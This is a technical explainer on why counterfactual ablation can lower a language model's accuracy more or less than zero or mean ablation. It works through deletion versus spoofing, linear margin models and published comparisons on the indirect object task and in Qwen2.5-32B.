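# Why counterfactual ablation can lower a model's accuracy more than zero or mean ablation, and whether it measures importance fairly

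## What do zero, mean and counterfactual ablation put in a component's place?

Ablation means overwriting the output of one component of a neural network while the network is running, then measuring how much worse the network does at some task. A component can be almost any size, such as a single neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside trained models, use ablation to estimate how much a component matters. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) compares the method to lesion studies in neuroscience, where a deficit in behaviour after damage to a brain region counts as evidence that the region helped to produce the behaviour.

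Ablation can't remove a component's output the way a surgeon removes tissue, because the network's later layers still read from the place where the output was. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has no null value for a component's output, so an ablation has to write something there. Zero ablation writes zeros, mean ablation writes an average, and counterfactual ablation writes the output that the same component produces on a different prompt, chosen to differ from the original in what decides the answer. Accuracy sometimes falls further under counterfactual ablation than under zero or mean ablation, and sometimes less far. What we can conclude about the component from this difference depends on what the replacement value contained.

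### How a transformer adds up its components' outputs

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps at every position in the text. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer consists of several parallel heads, which each move information from one position in the text to another, while an MLP layer works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of the research on ablation, has 12 attention layers of 12 heads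 each, 144 heads in all.

After the last layer, the vector at the final position is a plain sum:

final vector = token and position embedding + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLP layers

The model rescales this vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Since the components' outputs are added together, we can replace a head's output by subtracting its vector and adding another. Every later component takes the altered sum as input and may produce a different output, so the result of an ablation combines the loss of the head's direct contribution to the logits with the effects of any changes in later components.

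### The indirect object task and the ways of scoring it

Much of the evidence on ablation comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". The right continuation is the name that occurs only once, here "John". Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit, a subset of 26 attention heads that they claim is enough to produce it. Near the end of the circuit, the name mover heads attend from the last position of the prompt mostly to the name that occurs once, and copy it towards the output. Earlier heads steer them away from the repeated name.

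Accuracy is the share of prompts that the model gets right, so it depends on what counts as right. Wang and colleagues (2022) checked only whether the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name, which it did on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on IOI. The prompts differ, but scoring probably explains part of the gap, since the correct name received an average probability of only 49% in the 2022 experiments, with the rest spread over other words.

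Chance level is the accuracy of random guessing. It is 50% with two names to choose from, 25% with four options, and close to zero with the whole vocabulary. Accuracy can also fall well below chance, which missing information alone does not explain.

The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. If "John" has a logit of 15 and "Mary" one of 12, the difference is 3, which makes "John" about 20 times as probable as "Mary". If an ablation changes the logits to 13.5 and 13, the difference drops to 0.5, but "John" is still ahead, so accuracy on this prompt has not changed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than other metrics for a similar reason. Many components contribute a little each, and a metric with a threshold can miss a large contribution or attribute the whole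 effect to the component that happens to cross the threshold. They also warn that the difference can shrink either because the correct answer's logit fell or because the wrong answer's logit rose.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole output before and after the ablation, and it counts any change, including one that makes the model surer of the right answer. For each token, it takes the original probability p and the new probability q, computes p × ln(p/q), and adds up the results. Suppose there are only two tokens and the model originally gives the right one a probability of 0.9. If ablation lowers that to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. If ablation raises it to 0.99, the divergence is about 0.14.

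On any of these metrics, the ablation gap is how much worse the model does with the component ablated than with it intact. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure the gap as a rise in loss, which here is a penalty for predictions that differ from the intact model's rather than from the correct answers. A component can therefore have a gap even on prompts that the intact model gets wrong.

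### One operation with five replacement values

A(x) is the output of component A on prompt x, and M(x, a) is the model's output on x when the value a replaces A(x). All the common ablations compute M(x, a) and leave the rest of the network's weights unchanged, so they differ only in the choice of a. In the table, the component is a name mover head and x is the Mary and John prompt. The descriptions of the values are simplified.

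| Ablation | Replacement value a | What the head now writes on the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Nothing; the head drops out of the sum |
| Mean | The average of A over a set of prompts | Roughly "a name", with no particular name standing out |
| Resample | A on another prompt, drawn at random from the task | After "When Tom and Anna went to the park, Tom gave the book to": a push towards "Anna" |
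| Counterfactual | A on a prompt made by altering x | After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the apple to": a push towards "Mary" |
| Optimal | The single constant that leaves the loss lowest | One fixed vector, the same for every prompt in the task |

A head's output can be split into its average and its deviation from that average on the current prompt, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does. Mean ablation removes the deviation and keeps the average, while zero ablation removes both. Suppose a head writes 6 in some direction on half the prompts and 4 on the other half. Mean ablation replaces both values with 5, which is close to what the later layers usually receive, whereas zero ablation replaces them with 0, which the head never produces. Wang and colleagues objected to zero ablation because later components may rely on the average as a fixed offset, and they found its results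 noisy in practice.

Mean ablation also depends on which prompts are averaged. Every IOI prompt contains a name that occurs twice, so an average over IOI prompts would keep the information that some name is repeated, which helps with the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave the apple to", which have no single right answer. Later papers call these "ABC" prompts, and Li and Janson call ablation with their average counterfactual mean ablation.

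Resample ablation replaces a component's output with one the component produced on another, randomly drawn prompt, rather than with an average. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the rationale. When people say that a component doesn't matter for a task, they usually mean that its output carries no relevant information about the particular prompt, and rarely that the output could be any number. A random draw tests for that information fairly directly, because it preserves the usual spread of the component's values and breaks only their connection with the prompt.

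In counterfactual ablation, the experimenter chooses the other prompt. The version in the table changes the second "Mary" to "John", which makes "Mary" the correct answer for the altered prompt and a wrong one for the clean prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023) altered IOI prompts this way in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. In their comparison of methods on IOI, Li and Janson instead put in three random names, as Wang and colleagues did, and used the head's output on that one prompt without averaging. Both procedures count as counterfactual ablation, but only the swap provides a specific wrong answer that is also one of the two names in the clean prompt.

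The constant vector in optimal ablation has no formula, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the vector by gradient descent until the average loss over the task stops falling. They aim to separate deletion, the damage from losing the component's information, from spoofing, the damage from information that the replacement inserts.

### Total and partial ablation

Li and Janson also divide ablations by whether the replacement value a depends on the prompt x. In a total ablation, a is statistically independent of x, so it carries no information about the prompt. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are all total. Resample ablation qualifies even though its value changes from run to run, because that value is drawn independently of x. In a partial ablation, a may depend on x. Adding random noise to a component's output is an example, since some of the original signal remains.

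Counterfactual ablation removes only part of the information in a component's output because the experimenter builds the counterfactual prompt from the clean one. The swapped prompt in the table differs from the original by one word. A component's output on it can still reflect the sentence pattern, the two names and their order, and some of this may help the model. Li and Janson count this as a weakness of the method as a measure of how the model would perform without the component.

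The dependence can also work in the opposite direction. Under the swap, the head pushes towards "Mary" whenever the right answer is "John", and vice versa. If every prompt used just these two names, in equal shares, a value drawn at random would carry the right name half the time, while the swapped value never would. "Partial" therefore describes the information left in the replacement value and doesn't imply less damage.

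The distinction between the two classes is not always sharp. Wang and colleagues computed a separate mean for each of their sentence templates, to keep the grammar constant. Their mean ablation is strictly speaking partial, because the template of x determines which mean replaces the component's output. The replacement therefore preserves information about the grammar of x, but not about the names.

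### Where the methods came from, and their other names

In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) credit the zero ablation of attention heads to Michel and colleagues. In 2019, Michel's team removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed little. Li and Janson trace mean ablation to Ghorbani and Zou in 2020, two years before the IOI study.

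The practice of borrowing a value from another prompt developed separately, from causal inference, which accounts for much of the confusion over names. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) treats neurons and heads as mediators between a model's input and its output, like the bodily process through which a drug takes effect. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes interventions on a network in the formal terms of causal models, where intervening means setting a variable to a value. In this line of work, the method is called interchange intervention, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines as running a model on a base input while chosen variables take the values they would have on a source input. Counterfactual ablation is an interchange intervention with the clean prompt as the base and the counterfactual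 prompt as the source.

"Activation patching" is the most common name for counterfactual ablation and the least precise. Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues found that some authors also use the term for zero and mean ablation, and they propose using "activation patch" for any intervention on a network's hidden vectors.

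Patching can run in two directions. Noising, which includes counterfactual ablation, puts values from the counterfactual prompt into a run on the clean prompt to see what breaks. Denoising puts clean values into a run on the counterfactual prompt to see what restores the answer. In Zhang and Nanda's example, the model runs on "The Colosseum is in" with one component's output taken from "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the component matters if this restores the answer "Paris". The two directions can give different results. If an answer needs both component A and component B, noising either one destroys it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it.

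Causal tracing originally meant denoising with a corruption that needs no second prompt. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) added random noise to the embeddings of a sentence's subject, at three times the normal spread of such embeddings, and then restored clean internal states to see which ones let the model produce the correct fact again. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend avoiding the name because other authors have since used it for any patching of clean activations into a corrupted run.

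"Resample ablation" is the most confusing term when comparing methods, because papers use it for different replacements. In Redwood Research's basic case, the replacement value comes from a different, randomly chosen input in the dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda use the term for noising with any corrupted prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it for replacement with the value from a paired counterfactual input, which is the same as counterfactual ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) takes the values from ABC prompts. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) stores one value for each head, drawn from any prompt and any position in the text, and keeps it fixed across runs. A reported drop under "resample ablation" can therefore come from a random value or a deliberately chosen one, and readers can only tell which from the description of the replacement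 prompts.

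## Why can a wrong value do more damage than no information?

If an ablation only removes a component's information, the model may still get the right answer from its other components. If the replacement value comes from a prompt with a different answer, the later layers also receive evidence for that answer, and they process it like any other input. The other components then have to outweigh the false evidence as well as make up for the lost information.

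### Deletion and spoofing

On the Mary and John prompt, a name mover head's output carries the name "John". Replacing that output with a value that lacks the name causes what Li and Janson call deletion.

Spoofing, the damage from inserted information, can happen in two ways. The replacement may lead the model to treat the prompt as a different one, for example when the head's output comes from the swapped sentence, where "Mary" is the right answer. It may also contradict what the other components supply. For example, a head output taken from a sentence about Tom and Anna would push the model towards "Anna" in a sentence that doesn't mention her. Li and Janson warn that later activations could then become incoherent, because the combination never came up in training.

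Every total ablation deletes all of the component's information about the prompt, so if two total ablations do different amounts of damage, the difference must come from spoofing. Li and Janson use this point to justify optimal ablation, which raises the loss least of all total ablations. The expected loss of a randomly drawn replacement is an average over the possible values, so it can't be lower than the loss of the best single value. Any damage that zero, mean or resample ablation does beyond that of the best constant is therefore spoofing. Li and Janson concede that some spoofing may remain even with the best constant, since every value that the component can take may convey at least weak information to the later layers.

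Counterfactual ablation needs a separate argument because it is a partial ablation and may delete less than a total one. Li and Janson note in the slides for their paper that it still produces a higher loss than optimal ablation, and they attribute the difference to spoofing.

Researchers often say the problem with ablation is that it is out-of-distribution, meaning it puts the model in an internal state it never reaches in normal use. Li and Janson think this description fits internal components badly. A neuron's value usually follows almost exactly from the values of other neurons in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that never occurs naturally. Many of these combinations are harmless, because the later layers respond to the replacement as they would have to the original value. Conversely, an ordinary internal state can mislead the model. If the answer depends on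 one component alone, inserting that component's value from another prompt makes the later layers compute exactly what they would for that prompt.

### An example with two inputs

Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, x and x′, and two labels. It depends entirely on component A to determine the label. It outputs the probabilities (1, 0) on x and (0, 1) on x′, and the loss is the KL divergence from these intact outputs.

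A model that responded rationally to losing the information in A would output (0.5, 0.5). On input x, its loss would be 1 × ln(1/0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.69. (The paper prints log 0.5, which is negative, but a KL divergence can't be negative.) But if A(x′) replaces A(x), the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label, and the loss is 1 × ln(1/0), which is infinite.

The infinite loss depends on the classifier being certain, whereas a language model gives every token some probability. Without that certainty, the swapped value still raises the loss more than hedging does. If the intact model gives the right label a probability of 0.9, hedging adds 0.37 to the loss and the swapped value adds 1.76. At 0.99, they add 0.64 and 4.50. As the intact model's confidence rises, the loss added by hedging between two labels levels off at ln 2, while the loss added by a confident wrong answer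 keeps growing.

Statistically, the swapped value has lost no information about the right label, since anyone who knew about the swap could infer that label from it with certainty. It lowers accuracy because the rest of the classifier processes A(x′) as if it came from x.

A trained network may have no value of A that produces the hedged output of (0.5, 0.5). Li and Janson consider creating such a value by training the network with dropout, which sets randomly chosen components to zero. The later layers then learn that a zero carries no information, so zero ablation measures deletion accurately. But this means studying a different model, and dropout also encourages the network to spread the same computation over many components, which lowers the measured importance of each one and makes the behaviour harder to locate. For an existing model, researchers have to pick a value and find out how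 neutral it is.

### A linear model of the margin

A small linear model shows how large the extra damage should be under simple conditions. Suppose the right answer is "John" on half of the prompts and "Mary" on the other half. The margin is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. A name mover head adds 2 to the logit of the right name, and the rest of the network contributes r to the margin. The table shows a prompt where "John" is right.

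| Head's output | Added to "John" | Added to "Mary" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 0 | r + 2 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | r |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 1 | r |
| Counterfactual ablation | 0 | 2 | r − 2 |

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with an average that supports both names equally, so it leaves the same margin as zero ablation. If c is the head's contribution to the margin and r is the contribution of the rest of the model, the margin is r + c in the clean run, r under zero or mean ablation, and r − c under counterfactual ablation with the opposite answer. Zero and mean ablation therefore reduce the margin by c, while counterfactual ablation reduces it by 2c. Half of that larger loss comes from removing the head's support for "John" (deletion), and the other half comes from adding the same amount of support for "Mary" (spoofing).

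The second step requires a counterfactual prompt whose answer is the wrong answer in the margin. Many experiments meet this condition. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), for example, a typical pair of prompts differs only in whether a line of code tests for "≥ 3" or "≤ 3", which reverses its output. Li and Janson's IOI prompts don't meet the condition because their names are random. A head that copies "Brock" from such a prompt adds nothing to "John" or "Mary", so the margin between those two stays at r. Consistent with this, Li and Janson measured a smaller average gap on IOI for counterfactual ablation than for mean ablation.

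The contribution c covers the head's whole effect, including any changes it causes in later components. If a head adds 3 to the margin and a later component always cancels a third of that, c is 2. With the opposite answer inserted, the head subtracts 3 and the later component adds 1, for a net contribution of −2. The margin still falls by twice c, as long as the later components respond in proportion.

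In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested whether later components do respond in proportion. They had four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. In every model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for much of the verdict. They set these core neurons to values on a scale they call the dose, where +1 is the clean value, −1 is the value on the partner statement, and 0 is the midpoint. If later components respond in proportion, the margin at dose d is r + d × c in the notation used here.

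Of 81 later units that the core neurons could influence, 68 changed their contribution to the margin reliably with the dose. Of these, 52 worked against the core neurons' signal, and their opposition shrank as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues fitted a straight line to each unit's contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then checked the lines at +½ and −½. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model. Beyond −1, the response levelled off. These results support a linear approximation between the clean and opposite values, but only for one task and for the contributions of individual units rather than the margin as a whole.

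In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, inserting the opposite value into a single core neuron lowered the combined margin on a true and a false statement from 7.78 to 3.67. Ahmad and colleagues therefore attribute 52.7% of the total effect to this neuron. If the whole margin is linear too, inserting the midpoint value instead would have left a margin of about 5.7 and halved the neuron's share to about 26%.

### From margins to accuracy

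Doubling the loss of margin can much more than double the drop in accuracy, because an answer only changes when the margin crosses zero. Suppose c = 2 and r is normally distributed across prompts with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The clean margins then centre on 3, and accuracy is 99.9%. Under zero or mean ablation, the margins centre on 1 and accuracy is 84.1%. Under counterfactual ablation, they centre on −1 and accuracy is 15.9%. The drop in accuracy is 84.0 percentage points under counterfactual ablation, more than five times the 15.7-point drop under zero or mean ablation.

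Mean ablation turns right answers wrong on prompts where r is between −2 and 0, because the model needed the head to get them right. Counterfactual ablation does the same on these prompts and on all those where r is between 0 and 2. In the second range, the rest of the network pushes towards the right answer by itself, but too weakly to overcome the false evidence. The two ranges are equally wide, but r averages 1, so 68.3% of prompts fall between 0 and 2 and only 15.7% between −2 and 0.

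In resample ablation, the randomly drawn prompt has the same answer as the clean prompt half the time, and the margin stays at r + c. In the other half of the draws, the margin is r − c. The average margin is therefore r, and the average loss is c, exactly as for mean ablation. Accuracy, however, is the average of 99.9% and 15.9%, which is 57.9%. This is lower than under mean ablation because half of the draws do the full damage of a counterfactual ablation. Mean ablation lowers the margin by only c on every prompt, and most prompts have enough margin to stay correct.

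Ahmad and colleagues describe resampling from a balanced set of prompts in the same way, as a coin flip between doses of +1 and −1. Such a coin flip has a variance of 1, but in their data the variance ranged from 1.35 to 2.48 across the core neurons, because a neuron's value also differs between statements of the same class. Real resampling therefore scatters the margin more widely than the two-value model predicts.

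The size of the drop depends on how strongly the rest of the network supports the right answer, so it will not always be fivefold. The next table shows this by varying the average of r while keeping c at 2 and the standard deviation of r at 1.

| Average of r | Clean | Zero or mean | Resample | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 57.9% | 15.9% |
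| 0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| −1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 42.1% | 0.1% |

When r averages 3, the rest of the network can nearly always produce the right answer without the head. Mean ablation lowers accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point, while counterfactual ablation lowers it by more than a hundred times as much. When r averages 0, the counterfactual drop is exactly twice the mean-ablation drop. When r averages −1, the model relies on the head for most of its right answers, so mean ablation already removes most of them and counterfactual ablation can remove few more. The ratio is then only 1.2, and resampling does less damage than mean ablation because half of the draws supply the right answer. The head makes the same contribution in all four rows. A high ratio between the two drops may therefore reflect strong support for the right answer from the rest of the network, and is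 weak evidence that the head contributes a lot.

The sign of c also matters. Some heads in the IOI circuit make the right name less likely. If such a head contributes −1 and r averages 2, accuracy is 84.1% in the clean run, 97.7% under mean ablation and 99.9% under counterfactual ablation. Reversing a harmful contribution raises the margin twice as much as removing it.

### The same factor under squared error

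A similar result is known in statistics from permutation importance, which shuffles one input of a predictive model across the examples and measures how much the error rises. Suppose a linear model's prediction includes the term βx, where x has mean zero and variance V. If we replace x with its mean, the prediction is off by βx, and the mean squared error rises by β²V. If we replace it with x′, the value from another example chosen at random, the prediction is off by β(x′ − x). Since x and x′ are independent, their variances add, so the error rises by 2β²V.

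*Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) proves more generally that, in any model that adds up separate functions of its inputs, an input's permutation importance is twice the variance of its contribution. The paper stresses that this result depends strongly on the additive structure. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) derives 2β²V for linear regression and notes that dropping the input gives the same formula apart from a factor of 2.

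Li and Janson point out that the mean is the best constant replacement when the model is linear in the component and the loss is squared distance, as is the case here. The β²V measured by mean ablation therefore comes only from deletion, and the additional β²V from resampling comes from spoofing. Li and Janson also warn that the mean can be an arbitrarily poor choice with other losses or a nonlinear model.

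The calculation extends to counterfactual values. Let ρ be the correlation between the replacement value and the original, and suppose both have the same average and variance. The error then rises by 2(1 − ρ)β²V. Four cases cover the range:

- ρ = 0: a random draw, which costs 2β²V.
- ρ = −1: an exact reversal, such as swapping the two answers in the linear model above, which costs 4β²V.
- ρ = ½: a replacement that costs β²V, the same as mean ablation.
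- ρ = 1: a replacement identical to the original, which costs nothing.

A counterfactual value therefore does less damage than the mean if its correlation with the original value is above ½. This is one way the order of the methods can reverse. A counterfactual prompt will often produce such a value if it preserves most of what the component responds to.

### What the linear model leaves out

These figures depend on the assumptions that the replacement does not change r, that the margin changes in proportion to the replacement value, and that zero and the average both favour neither answer. None of these assumptions holds exactly in a transformer.

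Normalisation layers violate the first. The model rescales the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer, and again before the logits. In Li and Janson's simplified form, it divides each vector by its length. Suppose the final vector has a component of 3 in the direction that separates the two names and 4 in all other directions. Its length is 5, so the normalised margin is 3/5 = 0.6. If mean ablation lowers the 3 to 1, the length falls to about 4.12 and the margin becomes 0.24. If counterfactual ablation lowers it to −1, the margin becomes −0.24. The losses are 0.36 and 0.84, a ratio of about 2.4, compared with 2 without normalisation. With 40 in the other directions, which is closer to a vector with hundreds of dimensions, the ratio is 2.00. Dividing by a length can't change the margin's sign, so in this simplified form the last normalisation never changes which name is ahead.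 Earlier ones can, because they alter the input to later components. Ahmad and colleagues tested for this effect in their four models and found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the later units' response to a changed core neuron.

Attention is a more serious source of nonlinearity. A head gives each position in the text a score and passes the scores through a softmax, the same exponentiate-and-divide step that turns logits into probabilities. Suppose a later head chooses between two names, and the right one scores 6 higher, with 3 of the 6 coming from an earlier component. The later head then gives the right name an attention weight of 0.998. Setting the component's contribution to 0 lowers the weight to 0.953, while reversing the contribution lowers it to 0.5, a loss about eleven times as large. If the other sources had put the wrong name 3 ahead, the clean weight would have been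 0.5, and the two ablations would have lowered it by 0.45 and 0.498, almost the same amount. Softmax can therefore stretch or shrink the factor of 2 within a single prompt, much as the zero threshold does for accuracy across prompts.

A component's effect may also depend on what the other components are doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect measured by noising equals the effect measured by denoising plus an interaction term. The term is zero if the later computation is linear over the relevant range. Otherwise it can grow with the distance between the component's two values and with how much the rest of the network changes between the two prompts. They ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small on IOI by both measures. The rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the counterfactual prompts swapped the names, and 0.51 when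 the prompts used three new names, so an additive model describes closely matched prompts much better. An interaction doesn't necessarily change the doubling, because the rest of the prompt stays clean in both mean and counterfactual ablation. But it does mean that c describes the head in a particular context and may differ from prompt to prompt.

The average is neutral only when the answers are equally common. Suppose "John" is right on 75% of the prompts that go into the average. In the linear model, the head's average output then adds c/2 to the margin on the "John" prompts and subtracts c/2 on the "Mary" prompts. With c = 2 and r averaging 1, accuracy under mean ablation is 97.7% on the "John" prompts and 50.0% on the "Mary" prompts. Overall accuracy is 85.8%, close to the 84.1% for a balanced average, even though mean ablation pushes the model toward the wrong answer on a quarter of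 the prompts.

Even a balanced average can be far from neutral on a particular prompt. A neuron's values on a statement and its partner may be close together and both well above the overall average. The average is then far from their midpoint relative to the small difference between them. Ahmad and colleagues found pairs on which mean ablation amounted to a dose of magnitude 5.1, where 1 is the distance from the midpoint to either natural value.

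Zero can be far from the neutral value on every prompt. In the earlier example, a head alternates between 6 and 4. Suppose that 6 supports "John" and 4 supports "Mary". The neutral value is 5, so zero is on the "Mary" side and five times as far from neutral as either natural value. If the margin stayed linear over that distance, zero ablation would change it to r − 5c on the "John" prompts and r + 5c on the "Mary" prompts. The model would answer "Mary" practically every time and score 50%. Its average loss of margin would still be c, because a constant that takes support away from one answer gives the same amount to the other. Ahmad and colleagues make the related point that no constant replacement can reverse a component's signal for both answers at once. Only a replacement that depends on the prompt's own answer, such as a swapped value, can do that.

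A response that levels off beyond the natural range, as it did in their models, would limit this damage but make it hard to predict. The distance between zero and a component's usual values varies between models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the most relevant 1% of units in seven language models and compared the drops in accuracy on grammar tests. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, whose average activations are close to zero, the drops under zero and mean ablation had correlations of 0.988 or more. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and lowest, at 0.541, in GPT-2, where average activations are often well away from zero. Findings about zero ablation in GPT-2 may therefore not hold for mean ablation in the same model.

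## Does counterfactual ablation in fact cause the larger drop?

Counterfactual ablation causes the larger drop in some experiments but not in others. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Han and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy two to eight times as much as zero or mean ablation of the same neurons. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, Li and Janson found that it did less damage than zero, mean or resample ablation. The two experiments differ in model, components, metric and type of counterfactual prompt, so their results don't contradict each other.

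Few studies, even recent ones, apply all three methods to the same components. *Thinking Sparks!* compares zero and mean ablation of attention heads in reasoning models, and leaves counterfactual, resample and optimal ablation to future work. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation, and mentions the paired counterfactual value only as a further option. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) also chose between zero and mean ablation when they pruned GPT-2 small for three tasks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares zero ablation with "random" ablation, which in that paper means inserting the output of a different head. The evidence on counterfactual ablation therefore comes from a few direct comparisons and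 from experiments that compare some of the other methods.

### Accuracy in Qwen2.5-32B

Han and colleagues used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task has pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different right answers, such as "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =". Most tasks have about 1,000 pairs, and the smallest has 204. For each task, Han and colleagues picked the 0.1% of MLP neurons that seemed to matter most, about 1,770 of the 1.77 million in Qwen2.5-32B. They overwrote these neurons while the model worked on a different task. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the two tasks came from the same domain.

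| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Averaged over the four domains, accuracy drops by 18.3 points under counterfactual ablation, 4.5 under mean ablation and 5.0 under zero ablation. Han and colleagues expected this order because a counterfactual value is "not merely uninformative but actively misleading" and drives the model towards the wrong answer.

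The accuracy score counts a pair as correct only if the model prefers the right continuation for both prompts, which happens 25% of the time under random guessing. A model that favours the same continuation on both prompts fails the pair, so deletion alone can push the score well below 25%. For this reason, GPT-2 small scored only 3% on formal reasoning even without ablation. Since the score can fall below chance, a floor at chance level can't explain the smaller drops under mean and zero ablation.

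However, the way Han and colleagues chose the neurons may have favoured counterfactual ablation. They used attribution patching, which multiplies the difference between a neuron's values on the two prompts by the gradient, a measure of how sensitive the answer is to that neuron. The product estimates the effect of a counterfactual swap. A neuron with nearly the same value on both prompts gets a low score, even if setting it to zero would do great damage. They also kept only neurons with positive scores, which support the right answer, and left out neurons whose swap would help the model. Testing the neurons on a different task reduces this bias but probably doesn't remove it. In Qwen2.5-32B, the sets of top neurons for two tasks from the same domain overlapped by 12.4% on average, compared with 2.6% for tasks from different domains.

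The order reversed, by small margins, when the neurons had little to do with the task. Ablating language neurons during tasks from the other three domains lowered accuracy by 0.4 points with counterfactual values, 0.6 with the mean and 0.7 with zeros. A plausible reason is that changing "132" to "130" barely affects a neuron that tracks grammar, so its counterfactual value is almost the original one, whereas mean and zero ablation replace it with a different value. Differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence, but the same mechanism may have affected the results on IOI.

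The ratio between the two drops also varies between tasks, and accuracy alone cannot explain why. Mean ablation lowered accuracy by about the same amount in physical and social reasoning (1.8 and 1.9 points), but the counterfactual drop was 8.3 times as large as the mean-ablation drop in physical reasoning and 2.9 times as large in social reasoning. Under the linear model of the margin, the social neurons may contribute little, while the physical neurons may contribute more but have stronger support from the rest of the network. Testing this explanation would require measuring the margins.

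### KL divergence on the indirect object task

Li and Janson ablated the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time and measured each ablation gap by KL divergence. For each of these 156 components, they divided the gap under optimal ablation by the gap under each other method, then took the median ratio for each method. The table gives these medians and their reciprocals, which express each method's gap at the median component as a multiple of the optimal gap. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the ranking by counterfactual ablation, where 1 is a perfect match.

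| Ablation | Optimal gap as a share of this gap | This gap as a multiple of the optimal gap | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 9.0 | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 5.6 | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 3.2 | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 3.0 | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1.1 | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 1 | 0.907 |

By this measure, counterfactual ablation did the least damage of the established methods, and only slightly more than the best constant.

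Dividing the two percentages (33.0 by 88.9, or about 37%) doesn't reliably give the size of the counterfactual gap relative to the mean gap, because each percentage is a median of its own set of ratios, and different components may be in the middle of each set. Suppose three components all have an optimal gap of 1. Their mean gaps are 2, 4 and 10, and their counterfactual gaps are 3, 5 and 1. The median shares are 25% for mean ablation and 33% for counterfactual ablation. Dividing them would make the counterfactual gap three quarters of the mean gap, even though counterfactual ablation did more damage than mean ablation to two of the three components. Li and Janson's percentages are much further apart than those in the example, and their average gaps put the two methods in the same order, so the direction of the difference is fairly secure, though its exact size is not.

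The median component probably lies outside Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, which contains only 26 heads, and so contributes little to choosing the name. If a head responds to sentence structure rather than names, its output hardly changes when the names do, so counterfactual ablation leaves it nearly intact, while mean and zero ablation still overwrite it. Han and colleagues, by contrast, ablated only the neurons that responded most strongly to the difference between their prompts. Using the median can't explain the whole result, though, because the average counterfactual gap was smaller too, and components with large gaps weigh heavily in an average.

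Li and Janson suggest another reason. Their counterfactual prompts share all but a few tokens with the clean prompts, so the inserted value rarely conflicts with what the other components supply. They think this is the main reason the method is popular, and that a well-constructed counterfactual ablation is perhaps the best earlier way to measure the effect of deletion. Because the ablation is only partial, it may also underestimate that effect.

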